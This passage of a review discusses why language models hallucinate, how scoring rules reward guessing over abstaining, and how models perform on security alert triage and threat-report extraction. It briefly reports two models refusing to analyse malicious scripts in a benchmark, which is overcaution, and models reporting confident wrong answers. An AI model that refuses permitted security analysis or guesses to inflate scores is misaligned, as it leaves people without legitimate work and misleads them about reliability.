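p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to

p > t

For t = 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) An identification with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. For t = 90%, the penalty is 9, and even the 80% identification would lose a point on average. Similarly, if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the model should issue a warning only when the probability of a threat is above 75%.

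Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They call this an open rubric. To see what it would change, they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

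Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the models had to answer, so the safeguard picked the better of the two replies instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

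### Objections to the argument

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of models that have only been through the first phase of training. They give the example of a program that has a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer very few questions. The example shows that abstaining can remove errors, but not how many useful answers a general assistant would lose by doing so.

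Better models avoid some errors, but not all. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. But no model can work out an unlisted birthday or a flight plan that nobody filed, and guessing on such questions still raises a model's expected accuracy score.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarks that penalizing wrong answers isn't a new idea. Kalai and colleagues largely agree, and point to school and university entrance exams that have long deducted marks for wrong answers. They claim two narrower proposals as new: telling the model the penalty, and building it into mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests.

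A harder problem is that the rule gives credit for a correct answer whether or not the evidence supports it. If the model calls the silent aircraft military with no evidence and happens to be right, it gets the full point. Catching this would require testing the model on the same case with and without the decisive fact.

In the argument about incentives, the arithmetic proves that guessing maximises an accuracy score, and the trial shows that accuracy scores discourage a safeguard, but neither shows how much of a model's guessing is caused by developers chasing scores. Measuring that would require comparing two models trained the same way except for how their developers scored abstention.

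### Ratings, solvable tasks and unspoken doubt

Raters may also make models more confident by preferring assured replies. There is decent evidence that confidence rises during training on ratings. A chart from OpenAI, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterward. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four families of small open models. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points. It grew in all four families, with accuracy almost unchanged.

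Most of the damage from preference training disappeared when Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, and the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones had hardly changed. The training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without removing the information in them. The models even scored better after the training than before it when there was a stated penalty for errors.

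Both results measure the probabilities that models give to the letters of multiple-choice options. Neither shows how assured a model's wording is or what raters liked about the replies they chose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) attributes the loss of calibration to later training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. A rise in confidence after training fits his explanation and the one about raters equally well. Training on ratings can also help, since Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

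Training on tasks that always have an answer could teach a model that every question has one. AbstentionBench found that Tülu 3 abstained less after training on verifiable answers, which fits this explanation, but that stage changed more than how many unanswerable questions the model saw. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training a model on facts new to it first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

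Researchers have also intervened inside models to study the gap between internal doubt and written answers. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains, and that in one model changing the confidence changed the behaviour. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports how the rate of one type of error changed in ten small open models as an internal intervention grew stronger. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the rate fell from 38.0% to 14.7%, but in a Gemma model of the same size it fell only from 43.3% to 40.9%. At far stronger settings, eight of the ten models lost most of the improvement. Internal states affect whether some models abstain, but an intervention that works on one model may do little for another.

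The effect of scoring is proven mathematically, and experiments on some models support the effect of internal signals. Confidence has also been observed to rise during preference training, but this could have more than one cause. On this evidence, raters' preference for confident wording and training on solvable tasks both remain plausible explanations.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If models guess because nobody has told them how much an error counts against them, telling them should help. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 families. They have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. In the prompt, Moon told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a threshold, and said that abstaining earned credit equal to that threshold. Some prompts also included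 the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40.1% for the worst checkpoint, the model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For example, it would decline a question at a threshold of 50% but answer it at 90%.

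Other wordings had effects just as hard to predict. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer, without setting a threshold, produced 55% abstention. Adding a request for a reply of only a few words to the 75% rule lowered abstention to 9%.

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chances of being right, or because it doesn't compare that estimate with the threshold. To test this, Moon showed each model its earlier answer and the probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 on a smaller set of questions. When these two had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about three points.

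The failure may be partly due to model size. Unlike the 12 small checkpoints, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored better than always abstaining would have at the 75% threshold, and the commercial models in the SimpleQA trial did respond to the penalty. Larger models can also abstain too often. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In *I-CALM* (2026), as Moon summarises it, the reward for abstaining mattered far more than the size of the penalty for errors.

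### Applying the threshold outside the model

A separate program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model answer every question and measured its P(True), the probability it assigned to its answer being right. Moon then used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic success rate. The program released an answer only if the success rate was above the threshold.

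The table compares this with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The checkpoints got about 47% right when the prompt told them never to abstain, so the last column cannot exceed 47. The values in that column are approximate and derived from the published averages.

| Threshold | Method | Answered (%) | Right when it answered (%) | Right answers among all questions (%) |
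|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7 | 82 | 6 |
| 50% | External threshold | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9 | 84 | 8 |
| 75% | External threshold | 17 | 82 | 14 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8 | 81 | 7 |
| 90% | External threshold | 4 | 89 | 4 |

The "I abstain" line made the remaining answers more reliable, but it withheld more than four in five correct answers at every threshold. The external program at least reduced coverage and raised accuracy as intended. It scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. At 75% the difference in score was too small to be certain, and at 90% neither method scored much better or worse than declining every question.

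The external threshold has a serious weakness, because the conversion depends on the questions used to work it out. Moon worked it out on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, it let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. A conversion worked out on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. A radar unit would need past tracks with confirmed identities, similar to the tracks it expects to see, and few of them are likely to be of hostile aircraft.

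### Training a model to hold back

Training a model to abstain addresses the incentive to guess more directly than a prompt does. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline according to the stated threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% and none at 90%. At 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on and that should have led it to answer more often, it answered only 17%. At 75% it answered 1%. It declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with a converted confidence above 75%.

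After training on examples at four thresholds instead of two, the model responded more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But this caution was fragile. When the prompt included the request for a short reply, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score under the three-point penalty from −0.054 to +0.088 per question.

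Moon also tried to train models to state calibrated confidence. Two of three versions of OLMo 3 learned to report 29% for almost everything, which made them less overconfident on average but made their reported confidence useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B learned to report 14 different values, and applying a threshold to those values improved its score. These results all come from one training recipe on two small models.

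Reinforcement learning has a mixed record in the studies that Moon cites. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that a single model responded weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt, while separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better than an external threshold when errors carried a high penalty. Che and colleagues (2026) report that a model rewarded for abstaining can end up abstaining from everything. A fixed penalty may suit a unit whose errors are always about equally serious, but it suits a general assistant less well because a wrong film date and a wrong aircraft identification would carry the same penalty.

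None of these methods teaches a model to ask for the missing flight plan. The scoring rule gives zero to both a useful question and a flat refusal, so training on it doesn't favor the question. A rule could reward useful questions by continuing the exchange, scoring the final answer, and subtracting a little for the user's time. Suppose the flight plan would raise the chance of a correct identification from 60% to 95%, and asking for it subtracts 0.2 points. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, asking would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining and −0.6 for guessing. The subtraction would also train the model not to ask questions that couldn't change its answer.

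### Using a model's internal signs of ambiguity

Scoring rules of this kind treat all doubt alike, whether it comes from ignorance or from a note with two readings. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for a sign of ambiguity inside the model by comparing its internal numbers for ambiguous sentences and for clear rewrites of them. Shifting those numbers in the direction of the average difference made the model more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it was stronger for sentences that were actually ambiguous.

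The push also affected answers to clear questions. When asked for the current Dalai Lama's birth date, Llama 3.3 70B normally answered that there was no ambiguity. After the push, it called "the current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although "current" shows which one is meant. An officer would get the same kind of needless query about a clear note.

Nikas and colleagues then used the directions in training. Their method, DART, discourages changes to the model's internal numbers except along the ambiguity directions, most strongly on questions the model already gets right. On AmbigQA, a set of open questions with more than one reading, DART lowered Llama 3.3's calibration error from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material lowered it to 0.127, and DART with random directions lowered it to 0.136, so the ambiguity directions account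 for a small part of the gain. Pushing the internal numbers along those directions without training lowered the error only to 0.458.

The confidence here is a probability computed from the model's tokens. The certainty stated in the model's replies was far less accurate and improved less. Nikas and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models abstained more or asked better questions, so any increase in refusals is unknown. They also caution that the directions may capture something other than ambiguity, such as difficulty. For now, the method can give a separate program better confidence scores, but the officer reading the reply may not notice any difference.

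### Asking for several answers or several estimates

The two-answer safeguard in the SimpleQA trial is one of the simplest forms of repeated sampling, yet it takes three calls to the model for each question. It withholds right answers along with wrong ones, which is why accuracy fell under ordinary scoring. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Asking for several estimates in a single reply and averaging them takes less compute. People sometimes become more accurate when they average their own guesses. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this in models by asking for either one number or five numbers with weights. The set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two effort levels, and two open models.

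Jhang had fixed 45 statistical tests in advance, some on the biases themselves and some on the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven found an effect in the expected direction or a reliable difference. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was a change for the worse. After reading that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have put the event's probability at 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 points further from that. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about 4 points closer.

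Results for irrelevant numbers were just as uneven. Jhang showed the models a random number before asking them to estimate a quantity, and measured how far their estimates followed it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's score improved from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's worsened from 0.04 to 0.20. These two comparisons were descriptive and were not among the 45 tests.

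Asking for weights seems to increase error by itself. In a follow-up experiment, it raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points, while using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Five numbers in one reply also aren't independent, because the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones.

Jhang's study gave models base-rate problems, such as an indicator that catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, with a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. When asked for one estimate, the models came so close to the Bayes' rule answer that they had little room to improve. Asking for five estimates made Claude Sonnet 5.5 about one point less accurate. Older models neglected base rates on some problems. These newer models can evidently do the calculation when the prompt supplies every figure,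 but a real log rarely includes the false-alarm rate.

When the figures are part of a story, asking a model to work through the steps may make its answer more accurate. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini (2024) was off by an average of 10.9 points when it gave a single number, 19.3 when it gave five numbers, and 6.4 when it was asked to work through the update explicitly.

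### What the newest scores cover

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but that the problem remains. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, also measures a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists spring 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's rate does not mean that 86% of all its answers were wrong. The website is a second-hand source, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the spread is more informative than the exact numbers.

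The Arctic test found a similarly wide spread among later models from 2026, so a buyer can't tell how cautious a model is from its overall ability.

Neither these tests nor Anthropic's test of false premises includes ambiguous evidence. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions with one right answer, the Arctic test removes the right answer from a list, and Anthropic's test includes a false assumption. In each case the evaluator knows in advance whether the model should answer, decline or object. A reply to the observer's note about a "Falcon", or to two reports that contradict each other, should keep both possibilities open, and such a reply can't be scored as right, wrong or abstained. The conversation test at SemEval-2026 did include underspecified questions, and models scored far lower on those than on the answerable ones.

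## Reading cyber-intrusion reports and security alerts

Computer security staff routinely work with ambiguous and contradictory evidence. Monitoring software at a large organisation can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost all of them harmless, and staff in the security operations centre have to sort them. They also read cyber threat intelligence, which consists of reports and data on who attacks computer systems, how they do it and what traces they leave. Language models now help with both jobs, and researchers have tested them on most of the steps between receiving an alert and identifying the attacker.

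### From an alert to an attacker's name

In a hypothetical case, a company's file server sends a large amount of encrypted data to an outside address at 2 a.m., and the monitoring software raises an alert.

An analyst first triages the alert, deciding whether to close it or escalate it for a closer look. The alert alone isn't enough to decide, because a thief and a nightly backup can produce the same traffic. The analyst also needs to know the backup schedule, who owns the outside address and what the server does on other nights.

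If the transfer still looks wrong, the analyst extracts the traces an attacker left, such as web addresses and file names. Other teams can search their own logs for these traces, which are called indicators of compromise. The analyst needs the raw log or the malicious program, and must copy each value exactly because an address with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

The third step is to classify the method. The attacker may have sent a deceptive email, used a stolen password or exploited a flaw in the server's software. Data leaving the server doesn't show how anyone got in, so the analyst needs evidence from the moment of entry, such as the email itself.

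Attribution, or naming the attacker, requires the most evidence. Analysts compare the tools, servers and habits seen in an attack with those of known groups. But groups use the same tools, and some deliberately reuse traces that point to other groups. A trace is strong evidence for one group only if it is common in that group's attacks and rare in everyone else's. In many investigations, analysts should conclude that the attacker is unknown.

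A wrong early guess can lead to a wrong final report even when each step follows reasonably from the one before. Suppose a model sees night-time traffic to a backup company and writes "data theft" in the case notes. The next request reads "List the indicators from this data theft", so nobody looks for a backup schedule, and the backup company's address goes on the list. A search for that address turns up an old report on a group that once rented servers from the same company, and the final report names the group.

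Uncertainty also accumulates across the steps. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A model that accounts for only the last step could still report 80% confidence.

### Sorting alerts

Models have done well in some tests of alert triage. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), models labelled alerts as real or false. On a set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 got 34 right, including all 30 false alerts and four of the five real ones. On another set of 100, half of them real, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every real attack and correctly dismissed 46 of the 50 false alerts. The older GPT-4o mini got only 75 of the 100 and 18 of the 35 right. On the smaller set, it found as many real attacks as GPT-5 but mistook 16 of the 30 false alerts for real ones.

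The smaller set has only five real attacks, so a single miss lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. In the larger set, half of the alerts were real, and Claude raised false alarms on four of the 50 harmless ones, a rate of 8%. If instead only one alert in 10,000 were real, as in the earlier base-rate example, that rate would produce about 800 false alarms for every real attack. Models also had to choose one of two labels, so the test didn't measure whether they could recognise that they needed more information.

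A newer test makes the model look for the information itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through working monitoring software. They gave the model 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time. The attack had caused 225 of them. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate each alert.

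The researchers organised the model's work in five common ways:

- making a few searches and deciding at once
- choosing each search in light of the last result
- running several investigations and taking a majority vote
- reviewing and revising its own decision
- writing and answering a set of checking questions before revising

All five designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts (91 of 225), and the worst missed 70.2%. They escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts, although 18.0% came from the attack. These designs therefore tended to miss attacks, while GPT-4o mini in the March test had tended to raise false alarms. A security team can't assume that a model will make the less harmful kind of mistake.

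The records of the investigations suggest where the misses came from. When the model's searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place or at the wrong hour. Treating it as a sign of safety resembles the Navy's reading of radio silence before Pearl Harbor. (The comparison doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the misses, because alerts with few related records may simply be harder.)

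Reviewing its own work made the model less accurate. In the design where it revised its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. With the checking questions, it corrected 25 and got 132 newly wrong. Tsegai and colleagues found that during these reviews the model often reinterpreted the evidence already in the conversation instead of looking for more. The model also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may never be looked at again. In four of the five designs, it retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

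Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, to address these failures. One copy of the model plans the investigation and proposes a decision, and another runs the searches. A third, in a separate conversation, checks for contradicting or missing evidence. A fourth makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, and it requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated about 229 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which about 11 were false alarms.

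To compare the systems on one scale, the researchers used the F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (all detections + all real cases)

AIDA scored 0.958 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.371 to 0.744 for the five common designs. It still scored 0.952 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, so most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on a large model.

These scores may not carry over to other attacks. Two monitoring rules about web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have scored 0.989 without investigating anything, by escalating every alert from those two rules and ignoring the rest. On most networks, faulty programs and broken links also set off such rules. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. The comparison is good evidence that the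 organisation of an investigation matters, but weaker evidence that AIDA would miss only 3% of the alerts from a different attack.

The test had no "not enough evidence" answer, but an unsure model could have escalated the alert to a person, which would have had much the same effect. The five common designs often dismissed alerts instead.

### Recovering traces from malicious scripts

Attackers often start with a script, a program stored as readable text, which downloads the rest of their tools. They scramble the web addresses inside it so that a simple search won't find them. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether ten models could recover indicators of an attack, such as these addresses, by reading 634 such scripts without running them. Two security experts worked out the answers by hand and kept only the indicators that the script fully determined. The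 scripts contained all the information needed, so a model that got an indicator wrong had either misread the script or invented something.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest F1 score, 0.654, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, at 0.650. The best conventional extraction program scored 0.224. Terra found 91.7% of the indicators that appeared in plain text, but only 35.4% of those that required following the script's logic. About 31% of the indicators it reported were wrong.

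Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong indicators into ten classes.

| Class | What the model reported | Traceable to the script? |
|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | A correct value of the wrong type, such as a numerical address listed as a domain name | Yes |
| Normalization error | A malformed value that a fixed rule could repair | Yes |
| Granularity | The right address, but with too much or too little detail | Yes |
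| Near-copy | A distorted indicator, with characters changed or cut off | Yes |
| Benign shared service | A legitimate public service mentioned in the script | Yes |
| Source non-indicator | Some other piece of text from the script | Yes |
| Prompt echo | An example copied from the instructions | No |
| Generic placeholder | A stock example value, or an invented harmless service | No |
| Ungrounded invalid | A malformed value with no source | No |
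| Unattributed | A specific, valid-looking value with no source | No |

Small models often copied the examples from their instructions when they couldn't work out the real indicator. Copied examples made up 53% of the wrong indicators from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model, but about 8% of those from a 480-billion-parameter one. The strongest models more often produced near-copies or addresses with the wrong level of detail. On the hardest indicators, they also produced more unattributed values.

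Kim and colleagues conclude that stronger models report fewer obviously spurious indicators, but that their remaining errors are more plausible and may take closer checking. Direct counts support the first claim. The second is a reasonable inference from the kinds of error, but the researchers didn't measure how long analysts took to spot the errors. An analyst can filter out every example that appears in the prompt, but some other errors would be slow to catch because a well-formed address with no source looks just like a correct one. If the team blocks that address, it may cut off an innocent company and leave the attacker's real server untouched.

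The F1 score itself gives a model some reason to guess. Suppose a model has c correct indicators among n reported, and the answer key contains m. Its score is 2c / (n + m). Adding one more indicator, with a chance p of being right, changes the expected score to 2(c + p) / (n + 1 + m). This is an improvement whenever

p > c / (n + m)

and the right-hand side is half the current F1 score. At a score of 0.654, it pays to report any indicator with more than about a 33% chance of being right, even one that is probably wrong. A team that blocks every reported address would want a much higher threshold.

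The benchmark barely tests whether a model can recognise that a script contains nothing to report, because between 92% and 100% of the scripts in each group contained at least one web address. The researchers also had to leave out Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both models refused the samples, presumably because the scripts were malicious, so an analyst would have learned nothing from them about the evidence.

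The researchers tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-8B, by giving it exact decoding tools and extra training. Both helped, and together they raised the share of its reported indicators that were correct from 31% to 48%. But every version of the model found only 1% to 3% of the indicators that depended on the script's own logic.

### Reading whole threat reports

Unlike a script, a threat report combines many pieces of evidence. It may describe the attack in question, earlier attacks by the same group and similar attacks by others. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tests models on 350 complete reports about 86 hacking groups, covering campaigns from 2008 to 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. The researchers suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because they used passages of about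 18 to 163 words.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024 and since replaced. In the extraction task, a model read a report and listed the group responsible, the campaign (the group plus a start date), the software flaws the group had exploited and its attack vector (how it got in). In the second task, the model received only a group's name and description and had to give the group's country, type, goals, attack vectors and the flaws it usually exploits from memory.

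The researchers ran both tasks with instructions alone, with worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (further training) on part of the data. The table gives F1 scores for the extraction task, in the order GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Pro / Mistral Large 2.

| Information | Instructions alone | With examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
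| Group | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.68 |
| Software flaws | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Attack vector | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 |

With instructions alone, the models found 87% to 90% of the software flaws in the answer key, but 28% to 33% of the flaws they listed were wrong, so they added more than they missed. Mezzi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models confuse the flaws used in an attack with flaws from other attacks mentioned in the same report. This would be overinterpretation rather than invention, because the wrongly listed flaws do appear in the report.

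Examples and fine-tuning had mixed effects. Examples helped all three models with software flaws but made them worse at naming the group. Fine-tuning hurt most results but raised Gemini's score for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87, the largest gain in the table. The paper's summary that these methods only partly improve the results is fair, but the gains contradict the claim in its discussion that they do not improve performance.

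The fine-tuning results also seem to contain a mistake. GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores on every item in both tasks, to two decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all nine items, so the researchers may have entered one model's results twice. Gemini's results don't have this problem.

Answers from memory were much worse for details. Without examples, at most 21% of the software flaws a model attributed to a group were correct. The models named the right country for 70% to 78% of the groups. Gemini and Mistral correctly classified only 2% of groups as criminals, state actors or spies, but examples raised this to 54% and 36%. Such a large jump suggests the two models had partly misunderstood which labels to use.

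To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues gave each model the same input ten times, with settings that should have made the output as repeatable as possible, and calculated a range for the average score. The widest range was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. They describe the models as inconsistent, but these ranges are narrow, especially for extraction. A narrow range also doesn't show that an analyst would get the same answer each time, because a model could list one wrong flaw in one run and a different wrong flaw in the next and still get the same average score.

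The calibration test covered only GPT-4o, because the other two models didn't provide token probabilities. The researchers calculated confidence in each item by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer lists tended to get lower confidence. With instructions alone, GPT-4o's expected calibration error in the extraction task ranged from 0.13 for attack vectors to 0.28 for software flaws. Adding examples raised the error for all four items. Fine-tuning nearly doubled it for campaigns, from 0.25 to 0.48, but lowered it to 0.18 for software flaws.

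The abstract calls the models overconfident, but this measure gives the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. The direction is clear in one extreme case. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o had to name software flaws from memory, it got none right and had a calibration error of 0.91. If nothing is right, the whole gap comes from confidence, so the model must have been about 90% sure of answers that were all wrong. (This assumes that the score of zero really is GPT-4o's and not a copy of Mistral's.)

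The study also does not isolate the effect of length. Mezzi and colleagues show one example in which a model handles a paragraph perfectly but makes mistakes on the full report. Otherwise, they compare their scores with those of other papers, which used different models and tasks. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, a newer study, also suggests that length hurts performance, since models generally recovered fewer of the hidden indicators as the scripts got longer.

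The prompt restricted attack vectors to a fixed list, and the paper mentions no option for answering that a report leaves the vector unclear. Read out of context, one report on a group called APT37 appears to give the vector both as unknown and as a deceptive link sent by email, though the full context supports the link. A model given only part of that report would have good reason to say it can't tell, but it would get no credit for that answer.

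### Misleading similarities and conflicting reports

When models attribute an attack to a group, they can mistake a feature shared by many groups for one that is distinctive. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines failures by general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by models and agents built for security work.

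One agent, Cyber-Zero, attributed unusual outbound traffic from a bank's network in eastern Europe to the malicious program QakBot because the indicators were similar, but the attackers were using another program, IcedID. Other models took the use of Mimikatz, a widely available tool, as evidence for a particular group. Finding a tool that nearly every group uses barely helps identify which group was responsible.

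A document's layout can also create a false link. Microsoft publishes bulletins that list many software flaws together. After reading such a bulletin and a report that attackers had exploited one of the flaws, PrintNightmare, GPT-5 concluded that the same campaign had exploited all of them, although the others were connected to the campaign only by being on the same list.

Some conflicts between reports disappear on closer reading. For example, two companies may use different names, PlugX and Korplug, for the same malicious program. After the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories stated that Microsoft's patches fully dealt with the threat, while others warned that attackers' web shells (hidden pages that let them back in) remained on patched servers. A patch can close the original hole without removing an existing back door, so a model should recommend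 both patching the server and searching it for web shells. In the study, the conflicting reports left a system based on Qwen wrongly confident that the patches had worked.

Other conflicts are real. Cyber-Zero read several sources on one incident and linked it to two different groups, TA577 and TA551. Meng and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one if the agent presented each name as an established fact. But reporting which source named which group would be better than choosing one name for consistency. None of the study's failure types covers a model declining to name a group, so the study can't show whether models abstained when they should have.

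Meng and colleagues also describe how errors spread from one stage to the next. A model that retrieves the wrong flaw or the wrong program passes it on as fact, and the later stages can do little to disprove it. The study's examples support this better than its statistics do. For tasks without a single right answer, the researchers judged failure mostly by how far the text differed from a reference document, so a sound answer that was worded differently could be counted as a failure. Four models, including GPT-5, then sorted most of the failures into types, and people checked only a small share.

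Intelligence analysts challenge their own early guesses with structured analytical techniques, which normally take a trained group a long time. In a June blog post, *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) described building a team of AI agents to do this kind of work, and answered the title's question with "Apparently not". This was one person's weekend project, so it can suggest failures to look for in a larger test, but can't show how common they are or whether a better-built team of agents would avoid them.

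### What security staff have seen, and what they fear

The people who would use these systems worry most about missed attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models before. The researchers recorded what the staff had experienced or expected, but didn't measure how often the models were wrong.

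One manager described a false lead much like the file-server case. A model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night looked like data theft. It had no information about the company's normal routine. Another participant said that a model can't tell a real alert from a false one without information about the network where the alert occurred.

Some users reported better experiences. One team built a program around a model to check more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters, and the results pleasantly surprised an analyst there. The security chief of an international company reported that a model already handled part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within a short time. Neither gave an error rate.

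Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong dismissal will miss an attack. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, which is how automation bias begins. The security chief said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants thought models should lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people.

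That preference makes sense if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, but less so if the system acts on its own. One analyst argued that wrongly locking an account does little harm, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The manager with the backups pointed out that wrongly blocking a business partner or isolating an important server would disrupt the company.

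About half the participants blamed models' unreliable output on a lack of context, and one faulted security centres for failing to supply the right data. The backup case fits that explanation, but the test by Tsegai and colleagues suggests the explanation is incomplete, because the model could search the surrounding logs and still dismissed many attack alerts. Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants, who were experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged the causes of some failures.

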